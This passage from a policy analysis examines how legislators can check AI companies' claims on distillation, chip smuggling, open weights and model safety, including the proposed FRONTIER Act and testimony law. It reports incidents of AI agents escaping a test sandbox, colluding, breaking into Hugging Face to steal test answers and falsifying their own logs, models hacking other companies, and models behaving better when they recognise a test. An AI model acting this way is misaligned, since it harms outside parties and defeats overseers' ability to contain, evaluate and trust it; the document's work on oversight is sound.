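Cloud companies could provide better evidence. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon sees the traffic and Anthropic may see little of it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to many developers' models, so their cloud businesses don't depend on any one developer staying ahead. They are not neutral, because some have close ties to the accusers, and their privacy promises to customers may limit what they can reveal. Still, a committee that wants to check Anthropic's logs could start by asking the cloud companies whether their own logs match.

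### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Outsiders can't determine how much training on American models' outputs improves a Chinese model. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American outputs and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that analysts can't get. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, but that could be because their developers copied whatever was easiest to copy or because they concentrated on skills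 that customers pay for.

CNAS does try to show the scale. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges with Claude amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It says that even if the three companies had split the tokens equally, each share would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the set of model answers that R1 was trained to imitate, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. But an equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large.

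But DeepSeek, which made R1, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. The estimate implies 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so DeepSeek would have got between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens from Claude, less than R1's set, while MiniMax would have got at least 130 billion. Anthropic's figures suggest that distillation mattered a good deal to MiniMax, but they are much weaker evidence about DeepSeek, the company OpenAI singled out. DeepSeek may also have drawn on other American models or used accounts that Anthropic missed.

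CNAS also argues that capable companies would not go to this much trouble for nothing. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but a company might do the same for a small gain. Fudan's essay points to advances that could not have come from copying answers, such as DeepSeek's more efficient model designs. It also cites the popularity of Chinese models, but that doesn't show how their developers made them.

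Anthropic argues that Chinese advances do not prove that controls on chip exports have failed, because those advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". This part of its argument deserves the most suspicion. If Chinese models had stayed far behind, Anthropic could have said that the controls were working. Now that they are closer, it says that distillation explains why and that this "reinforces" the case for controls. If Anthropic would support controls in either case, its support does not depend on how well Chinese models perform.

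### Does it endanger anyone else?

Anthropic loses money when a competitor copies its work, but that alone doesn't make the competitor a security threat. Anthropic argues that the danger is wider because a distilled model keeps the original's abilities but loses its safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a biological weapon, and China's military and security services could then use the model.

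The campaigns that Anthropic described targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic did not report that any of them included questions about weapons, but better coding helps with hacking, so the worry about cyberattacks has some basis. Its claim that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards is a prediction. It reported no test of this, even though several of the accused companies publish models that anyone can download and question. Even if a test showed that these models answer dangerous requests more often than Claude does, it would not show that distillation was the cause, because a developer who built a model without any help could also leave out the safeguards.

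CNAS has some evidence that Chinese AI serves China's military. A Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek's AI. But the unit might have used DeepSeek's models even if DeepSeek had never used Claude.

Policymakers who act on these accusations could also harm bystanders. The three agencies suggested that American companies give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. As The Next Web notes, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

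### Nvidia and the smuggled chips

Nvidia has had a commercial interest in denying that chip exports pose a threat. US rules require a license to send advanced AI chips to China, and reports of smuggling strengthen the case for stricter rules. In 2025, while Nvidia was seeking such licenses, its CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips.

The table compares Huang's statements with prosecutors' allegations. Its sources are a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) and the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

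| Date | Huang's statement | What prosecutors alleged |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2025 | "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" | Smugglers had sent at least $510 million of servers to China since late April (alleged in March 2026) |
| November 20, 2025 | Again denied that anyone was diverting chips | Smugglers had sent Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand (announced the same day) |
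| April 30, 2026 | Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero" | A front company had bought $2.5 billion of servers, many for shipment to China (alleged in March 2026) |

Huang may have been sincere when he said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling. According to the indictment, the smugglers later put thousands of fake servers in a warehouse to fool auditors from the company that had built the real ones, and used a hair dryer to move the serial number stickers. Nvidia was further from the buyer than the server maker was, so if the smugglers could fool the server maker, Nvidia could have seen nothing wrong. But that also means Nvidia's lack of evidence was never much reassurance. Huang's argument that a two-ton system is hard to smuggle was also poor, since the defendants allegedly just repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. It is harder to excuse him for repeating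 the denial in November.

In March 2026, Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote that Huang's remarks might have misled officials deciding on Nvidia's licenses, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Warren then invited Huang to a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11. Attendance was voluntary, and Huang declined. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales* reports that he offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead.

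At the hearing, Warren said that Huang "will not show up here to repeat those claims under oath", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). She asked Feith, a former member of Trump's National Security Council, how worried people should be about the chips falling into the wrong hands. "Very worried," he replied, citing China's military, domestic repression and competition with American cloud companies in other countries. The last is a commercial concern. He described what China could do with the chips but did not address whether smugglers had sent them there.

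Huang's refusal is weak evidence that he had something to hide. Warren was a hostile questioner with her own export bills to promote, and an executive whose statements were all true might also have declined. But the refusal does show that he preferred private channels. He later had dinner privately with Republican senators, which left no transcript.

Warren's sources also need some scrutiny. Her letter cites a Culper Research report alleging that more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue still came from China. Culper is a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, so it had as clear a stake as Huang.

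Huang finally testified to the committee on December 3, 2026. He said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

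The committee learned little from Huang's admission about smuggling because it came so late. By then, prosecutors in four US cases had traced about $974 million in Nvidia hardware to China and obtained two guilty pleas, according to *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026). Other defendants deny the charges.

The independent evidence shows that smuggling happened, but it doesn't show that Nvidia took part. Taiwan charged nine people in August, one of them from Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports that the authorities were not investigating the company itself. Nvidia says it didn't know. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded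 the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company. Those letters should be more useful than further questions about what Huang believed.

### Anthropic's stake in export controls

Anthropic's interest in chip exports is the opposite of Nvidia's. It has no Chinese sales to lose, and any shortage of chips in China slows competitors such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Staying out of China, which Anthropic says it did for national security reasons, was arguably a sacrifice, but having already made it, the company gives up little more by supporting export controls.

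Nvidia's opposition and Anthropic's support are about equally uninformative. The smuggling cases help Anthropic's argument in one respect, because they show that Chinese buyers want the chips enough to pay smugglers for them. They also show that smugglers can get around the existing controls. A committee can't tell from either fact how much safer stricter controls would make anyone, because that depends on what the buyers do with the chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) provides some evidence on that, though a purchase doesn't show how a university used the chips.

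Anthropic says that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, so chip controls limit distillation too. CNAS says that distillation saves Chinese developers computing power, because American machines do part of the computation. Both could be true, but if the saving is large, distillation makes chip controls less effective. A company that wants both problems solved has a reason not to emphasize that.

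### Who gains from open weights?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, modify it and try to remove its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their most powerful models but keep the weights private, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of many of their models.

Anthropic says that if developers release distilled models openly, dangerous abilities will spread "beyond any single government's control." The company would also like less competition from free downloads. According to Fudan's essay, even paid access to DeepSeek's V4-Pro model was far cheaper than similar American products, at $3.48 per million tokens of output.

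People who favor open models also make safety arguments. A company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to anyone, and no government can switch the model off. The second point became more persuasive in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Fudan's essay treats American talk of security as an excuse to shut out competitors. But openness also helps Chinese developers commercially by winning them users who might not trust a service run from China.

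"Cost and fine-tunability are the drivers" when businesses choose Chinese models, not safety, according to Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University in Gioino (2026), *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. DoorDash, for example, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese open models for routine analysis. American developers are also building products on Chinese models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. This is good evidence that open models threaten the revenue of closed ones, but it doesn't show that either kind is safer.

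Each side makes a valid point that policymakers can accept without taking its word for it. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so releasing a dangerous model would be a permanent mistake. But outsiders can test an open model thoroughly without asking its developer's permission.

The harder question is how much more damage an attacker could do with an open model than with a closed one. Closed models' safeguards also fail, as they did in the government test that produced plans for a terrorist attack. A fair test would give the same dangerous tasks to people using each kind of model and count how many each group completed. Neither Anthropic's post nor Fudan's essay reports such a test.

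Google has interests on both sides of the debate over Chinese open models. It has reported distillation campaigns against its own models, while CNAS lists Google's cloud business among those that offer customers open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. If a Google executive testified about the danger of Chinese open models, the committee would need to ask whether Google's model business or its cloud business stood to gain.

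## Can a company's assurance that its AI is safe be checked?

A company's claim that its model is safe is too vague to check. A committee first has to break it into narrower claims.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers write safety cases, which are reports that use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. These reports are already common in aviation and nuclear power. The setting matters because a model that is safe as a chatbot may not be safe when it works unsupervised inside the company that built it.

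### Four claims in one

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold but that it would soon release the model broadly. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), only trusted testers would get the most powerful hacking functions at first. OpenAI was making separate claims about what Astra could do and how well its safeguards worked. A lawmaker who accepted both would still not know how Astra behaves when it isn't monitored or whether a thief could copy it.

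| Claim | Best evidence | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do something dangerous | Skilled testers try hard to make it do so, with its safeguards off | The company, or outsiders to whom it gives that version |
| The model behaves well | Records of what it did in ordinary work, including its failures | The company, or outsiders whom it lets read the records |
| The safeguards work | Experts try to get around them in the product as sold | Any customer, within the company's terms of use |
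| The company is secure | Experts try to break in, or to get a model out; incident logs | The company, or outsiders whom it lets attack its systems |

A capability test can prove that a model can do something, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may have given poor instructions or too little computing time, and criminals with more patience may succeed. The testers also need a version of the model without safeguards, because otherwise they can't tell whether it refused or was unable to do the task.

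Tests of safeguards can miss failures that are rare but add up at scale. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model's help with a weapon, and all of them fail. The testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts succeed. But at a success rate just under 1%, a million attempts would produce nearly 10,000 successes. Real attackers would succeed more often, because they learn from their failures and share what works.

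Behavior is hard to test because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would break its rules in ordinary use. If a test catches 80% of such models and passes every well-behaved one, a pass lowers that chance to about 5%. But if three-quarters of the models it would have caught recognize the test and behave well, the test catches 20% of the bad models, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 17%. A company can't easily find out how often this happens, because the models it needs to count are the ones that behave well when tested.

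### Who does the checking?

The table compares four kinds of evaluator.

| Evaluator | Access | Who controls publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Everything | The company | The company |
| A paid outside tester | Whatever the contract allows | Often the company, through the contract | The company |
| A government body | In the US, mostly what companies volunteer | The government | Taxpayers |
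| An embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | Depends on the agreement with the company | Depends on the agreement with the company |

A company has the best access to its own models, but even an honest company can give a false assurance. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It found that a contractor had put a test environment online by mistake months before, and that its models had then hacked three other companies, stealing data from one and planting malware at another. If a senator had asked Anthropic in June whether anything like this had ever happened, an honest witness would have said no, because the company had not yet discovered the attacks.

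A paid outside tester is more independent than the company's own staff, but it wants the company to hire it again. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, compare outside evaluation of AI to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated and so had an incentive to rate them highly.

A company's rival has no commercial incentive to exaggerate the safety of that company's AI. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse. The finding about o3 deserves more trust because it went against Anthropic's interest. But these models were already public, and neither company is likely to let the other test its unreleased ones.

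Government testers don't depend on a company for business, and they can handle classified information. But the public, and sometimes Congress, may never learn what they found. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it cited an undisclosed security concern. In August, five Democratic senators wrote that the concern turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the department and Anthropic had negotiated for 18 days out of public view. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the senators had to ask which agencies evaluate models and what role is played by the government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also asked whether outside experts could take part.

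Yew and Judge cite a report that the UK AI Security Institute often does not publish its test results or reveal whether companies acted on them, for "security and intellectual-property reasons." A company can then tell lawmakers, perhaps truthfully, that the institute tested its model, but they have no way to learn whether the model did well. Lawmakers should ask the company to let the institute answer their questions directly.

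Embedded evaluators can follow up on what they find, and may notice things that the company did not think to show them. Unlike the Boeing engineers who certified the company's airplanes for the FAA, they are not employees of the company they evaluate. But the company can still stop inviting them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

### The Hugging Face attack

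In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI described "science-backed" tests that would show accurately whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. The attack happened during a test of its models' hacking skills. A committee could easily have mistaken a promise to measure a model's abilities for a promise to contain the model during the test.

OpenAI disclosed the attack in July 2026. According to Freedman and Hadfield's summary of its account, several models escaped from a test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI said it had as well. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which dozens of other groups also signed, says that OpenAI did not notice for a week. Both statements could be true if OpenAI noticed the activity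 only after a week. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI admitted in a report published on August 26 that it could have reacted sooner.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own findings the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began on July 11. Many of the agents had tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they were looking for ways to cheat. They seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test more than to steal the answers.

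Working together, the agents in this attack achieved things that none could have achieved alone, so a company that tests one agent at a time may underestimate what its models can do. Some agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task, so an assurance that a model understands its limits is not enough. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined, so even a company's logs may need checking.

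OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It limited the period METR could examine and excluded its own handling of the incident. It also excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its systems, both of which it had described at a security conference. It could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says it disclosed in the report any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

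METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It wrote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It had no obvious reason to admit this unless it was true. Its findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so the company's influence probably affected the report's emphasis more than its substance, but an outsider can't measure how much it affected either.

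The investigation also shows why repeated access matters. OpenAI first planned to host the researchers for two days. After they questioned how the company had put its data together, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of records. If they had visited only once, they would have had to rely on the first set. Even after six days, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable."

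According to The Decoder, METR says future investigators need more access, so that they can run the models involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They could then study why a company's training produced agents that would attack a stranger, as well as what the agents did.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents can't escape with current systems, so a company that makes this promise is promising too much. A committee would learn more by asking how quickly the company would notice an escape and when it last tested that.

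### Findings that nobody can publish

Even an evaluator with full access and complete independence would face a problem if publishing its evidence would help attackers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

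Outsiders can check very little of what Anthropic and OpenAI say about the encryption flaws their models found. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies did not name any affected algorithm, so other cryptographers don't know where to look. The companies also say they "promptly" told the government, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, which outsiders would need to check that claim.

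The National Security Agency (NSA) had warned on December 2 that the discoveries were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, because the agency has great expertise in cryptography and no AI model to sell. But in a second statement that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be right if the weaknesses mainly endanger information that must stay secret for years. Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, and no one else could without the details.

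The government is also not a fully independent check on the companies' reassurance. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements on December 5, after a week of alarm in which Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. The companies had consulted officials on what to disclose and when. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation with them essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security," so the government had its own commercial reasons to calm the public.

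The companies' actions are slightly more informative. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that both have moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. That costs money and suggests they take the weaknesses seriously. But the NSA had just told everyone to hurry, so they might have done the same even if they had found nothing.

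Anthropic has published less dangerous findings. In July 2026, its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On November 30, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, and independent cryptographers were able to say that it was not practical. Outsiders therefore have to trust a company on the findings that matter most to the public, because the ones they can correct are those that matter least.

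Outsiders can check a secret finding without publishing it. If an attack is practical, an independent tester could create a new key with the affected method, give the company only the public half and see whether it can work out the secret half. The tester would learn that the attack works without learning how. If the weakness is only a theoretical shortcut, cryptographers with security clearance would have to read the proof. The companies could also leave a sealed, dated record of their discoveries with a congressional committee, which could open it once everyone has changed their encryption. The public would then at least learn how promptly the companies had acted.

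### Can safety tests keep regulators away?

Outsiders see too little of company tests, but Yew and Judge worry that even a good test can help a company avoid regulation. They borrow law professor Tim Wu's idea that technology can reduce the law's burden on a company, either by taking an activity outside existing rules or by influencing which rules lawmakers write next. They put AI evaluations in the second group.

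Yew and Judge argue that AI companies tell the public their tests are rigorous enough to trigger extra safeguards when a model becomes dangerous, but tell lawmakers that the science of testing is too new for binding rules. They quote OpenAI calling the science "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei writing in 2024 that this was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early." They argue that governments and academics respond by funding research on evaluations, which makes the companies' voluntary systems look more scientific and allows binding rules to be delayed.

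A test can be good enough to detect a danger but too crude to show that a model is safe, just as a smoke detector can warn of a fire but can't prove that the wiring is sound. A company therefore contradicts itself only if it offers a passed test as proof of safety while telling lawmakers that nobody knows how to test for it. A committee can ask a witness which of the company's test results would justify a government order to stop a release. If the witness says none would, the committee shouldn't treat those tests as a reason to leave the company alone.

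Yew and Judge also describe how officials can mistake a technique for a guarantee. They cite European Parliament documents that said Anthropic's Constitutional AI "ensures" that a model follows written principles. In this training method, AI systems judge the model's answers against those principles. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's own three break-ins show that no training method ensures that a model will follow them.

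The paper is less convincing about what companies intend. Yew and Judge say they are not claiming that the techniques fail to protect people, and they don't show that any legislature would have passed a stricter law if companies had not been running tests. They also wrote before 2026, when Amodei proposed that outsiders test the largest models and that the government be able to block a release. That proposal would be odd if companies ran evaluations only to keep regulators away.

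There is also a good case for companies testing their own models. In the December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that people come to trust cryptography when repeated attempts to break it fail. Companies can also test their models before anyone else can use them. Freedman and Hadfield, who want independent verification, accept that the companies have most of the expertise in frontier AI safety. A law that discouraged companies from testing would leave everyone knowing less. But these arguments don't justify letting only the companies see the results.

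### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to let independent verification organizations, licensed by a new Commerce Department official, check their safety measures. The requirement would cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's bill would burden startups hardly applies here.

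The bill would fix several weaknesses in METR's arrangement with OpenAI. A verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and it would have to report any important limit on its access. It would also examine models that a company uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would then publish a redacted version, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

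Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but that period would start only when the developer had good reason to believe an incident had happened. If OpenAI really took a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face, the government could have learned of it ten days after it happened. The three break-ins by Anthropic's models could have gone unreported for months without violating this rule.

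Under the bill, a developer would choose its own verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies have. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke the license of a verifier that approved an unsafe model, so verifiers would take some risk by being lenient. But the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An official could reduce the conflict by assigning verifiers to companies.

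It is also hard to test whether a company meets the standard that verifiers would apply. Its precautions would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the precautions were adequate, because one expected the model to cure more diseases. The company also knows more than a verifier about what its model might be good for, and has a commercial incentive to be optimistic.

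Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising so far because it licenses verifiers instead of writing into law technical standards that would soon be out of date. Freedman and Hadfield also support it, but they too have a stake of sorts. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes a market for verifiers. Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote a 2023 paper on regulatory markets, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites. A committee that asks companies about their interests should also ask advocates of verification about theirs.

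A company might also support the FRONTIER Act for a reason unrelated to verification. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic AI risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that California's governor recently signed one law under which the state will designate independent verifiers and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. Lawmakers who hear a company praise the bill should ask whether it would still support it if states could keep their own rules.

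Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

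## How can committees and agencies get more reliable testimony?

Until a law such as the FRONTIER Act gives outside experts a right of access, committees and agencies have to rely on their existing powers. They can compel witnesses to attend, put them under oath and demand their documents. These powers work well for questions about past events but poorly for questions about the future, which members most like to ask about.

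### What happens to a witness who lies?

Under US perjury law, a witness who swears to something important without believing it can go to prison for up to five years. But the statement has to be false, not just misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction, because it was the lawyer's job to notice that he hadn't answered and to ask again.

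An AI executive could also avoid a question by answering a different one. If asked whether any of the company's models had ever broken out of a test, the executive could reply that no customer had ever reported such a problem. Members of Congress usually get five minutes each for questions, so they have little time to notice that the question wasn't answered and ask it again.

Perjury law is also hard to enforce against statements of belief. The tobacco executives swore in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and prosecutors never charged them with perjury.

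Lying to Congress or a federal agency can be a crime even when the witness isn't under oath. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code bans knowingly false statements to federal agencies on important matters, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases. In Congress, it covers a committee's "investigation or review" and some administrative matters, so a defendant could argue that an ordinary hearing on a bill doesn't count. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty under this section in 2018. He had told two congressional committees in writing that a project to build a tower in Moscow ended months earlier than it did, a lie prosecutors could prove because it was about a date.

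Two newer laws apply specifically to AI companies. California's SB 53 bans developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests for information.

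| Law | What it covers | Maximum penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US perjury law | Sworn statements the witness does not believe | Five years in prison | Answers that are true but misleading |
| Section 1001 | Knowingly false statements to agencies and congressional investigations, sworn or not | Five years in prison in most cases | Perhaps ordinary hearings on bills |
| California's SB 53 | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's own models | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Claims about rivals or the cost of rules |
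| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher | Anything the Commission did not ask about |

SB 53 would cover an answer like Bronston's, because it bans misleading statements as well as false ones. A company could violate it by exaggerating a model's danger to win a favorable rule, as well as by hiding a danger. But SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect most sincere forecasts. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A false statement about a smaller break-in might not be covered. And if California tried to punish a company for its testimony to Congress, the company could argue that the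 First Amendment protects what people tell legislators.

The penalties differ greatly in size. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, while the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion. The EU law is also the only one of the four that explicitly punishes incomplete answers, which matters because Boeing misled its regulator mostly by leaving things out. However, that provision applies only if somebody has asked the company a question.

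### Getting witnesses and documents into the room

A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over documents. The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can compel testimony because it needs information to legislate. The threat of a subpoena is often enough to get witnesses to appear. In November 2023, a Senate committee subpoenaed the heads of X, Snap and Discord over children's safety after they had repeatedly refused to appear. According to Fortune (2023), X then offered new dates, and the committee expected the heads of Meta and TikTok to come voluntarily.

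Congressional subpoenas are slow to enforce. Ignoring one is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. In 2022 it charged former Trump adviser Peter Navarro but declined to charge another, Mark Meadows, though the House had referred both. A company on good terms with the administration therefore has less reason to fear a subpoena.

Agencies usually have to go to court to enforce a subpoena. Elon Musk skipped an interview with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on September 15, 2023, despite a subpoena about his purchase of Twitter, according to the Associated Press (2023). A court was enforcing the subpoena by February 2024, and Fortune (2024) reports that the judge called the testimony "not unduly burdensome." Musk agreed to testify only in late May, after another court order, according to The Washington Times (2024). The dispute over this one interview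 lasted more than eight months, even though he had already testified twice in the same investigation. AI companies can release several versions of a frontier model during a delay that long.

Members of the minority party in Congress have a harder time getting testimony, because the majority controls the committees that issue subpoenas. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of 19 House Democrats, asked Speaker Mike Johnson on August 10 to immediately schedule open hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath and independent experts would also testify. Among other reasons, they cited the attack by OpenAI's agents and the three break-ins by Anthropic's models.

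Seven weeks later, no such hearing had taken place. According to Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, the New York City Council could still say in late September that its own hearing would be the first public testimony under oath from major AI firms since the incidents. Private meetings were easier to arrange. Stanciuc reports that when Altman and Huang were due to see Senator Warner in July, his spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda.

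Documents are often more useful than an executive's appearance. A chief executive may not know what happened in a particular test, while a log written at the time wasn't written to impress a committee. A good request also covers results the company chose not to publish. If a committee asks for "your safety tests" on a model, the company can choose which ones to send. If it asks for a list of every dangerous-capability test run between two dates, including unfinished ones, and then for the results, the company can't hide a bad one without breaking the law. Such requests take time, since companies may object that documents are privileged or secret, or send so many that the staff can't read them. The secrecy objection is weaker than it sounds, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, and committees can keep trade secrets confidential.

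The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file special reports under Section 6(b) of its founding act, even when it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships in AI, and its staff published a report a year later. US agencies need White House approval to put identical questions to ten or more companies, but this rarely matters because there are so few frontier developers. The FTC's remit is consumer protection and competition, though, so it might have trouble justifying a study of loss of human control.

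Written questions after a hearing take even less effort. A member can ask again about whatever the witness dodged, and the company can't say it needs time to check. But lawyers write the answers, and a committee that doesn't follow up gets replies like the one OpenAI gave Senator Schatz about its old commitments. Members get the best answers when they ask for a date, a number, or a yes or no. They should also ask the company to correct any answer that turns out to be wrong. Under such a duty, Anthropic would have had to correct any earlier denial once it discovered its own models' break-ins.

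### New York puts both sides under oath

The New York City Council used several of these tools in October 2026. Its speaker, Julie Menin, invited five AI companies to testify in mid-September. Meta accepted, while Google and Anthropic declined by the deadline. Menin then authorized subpoenas for the four that had not agreed. According to Stan, OpenAI and Google accepted the day before the subpoenas were due, and Anthropic accepted late that night. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, didn't come.

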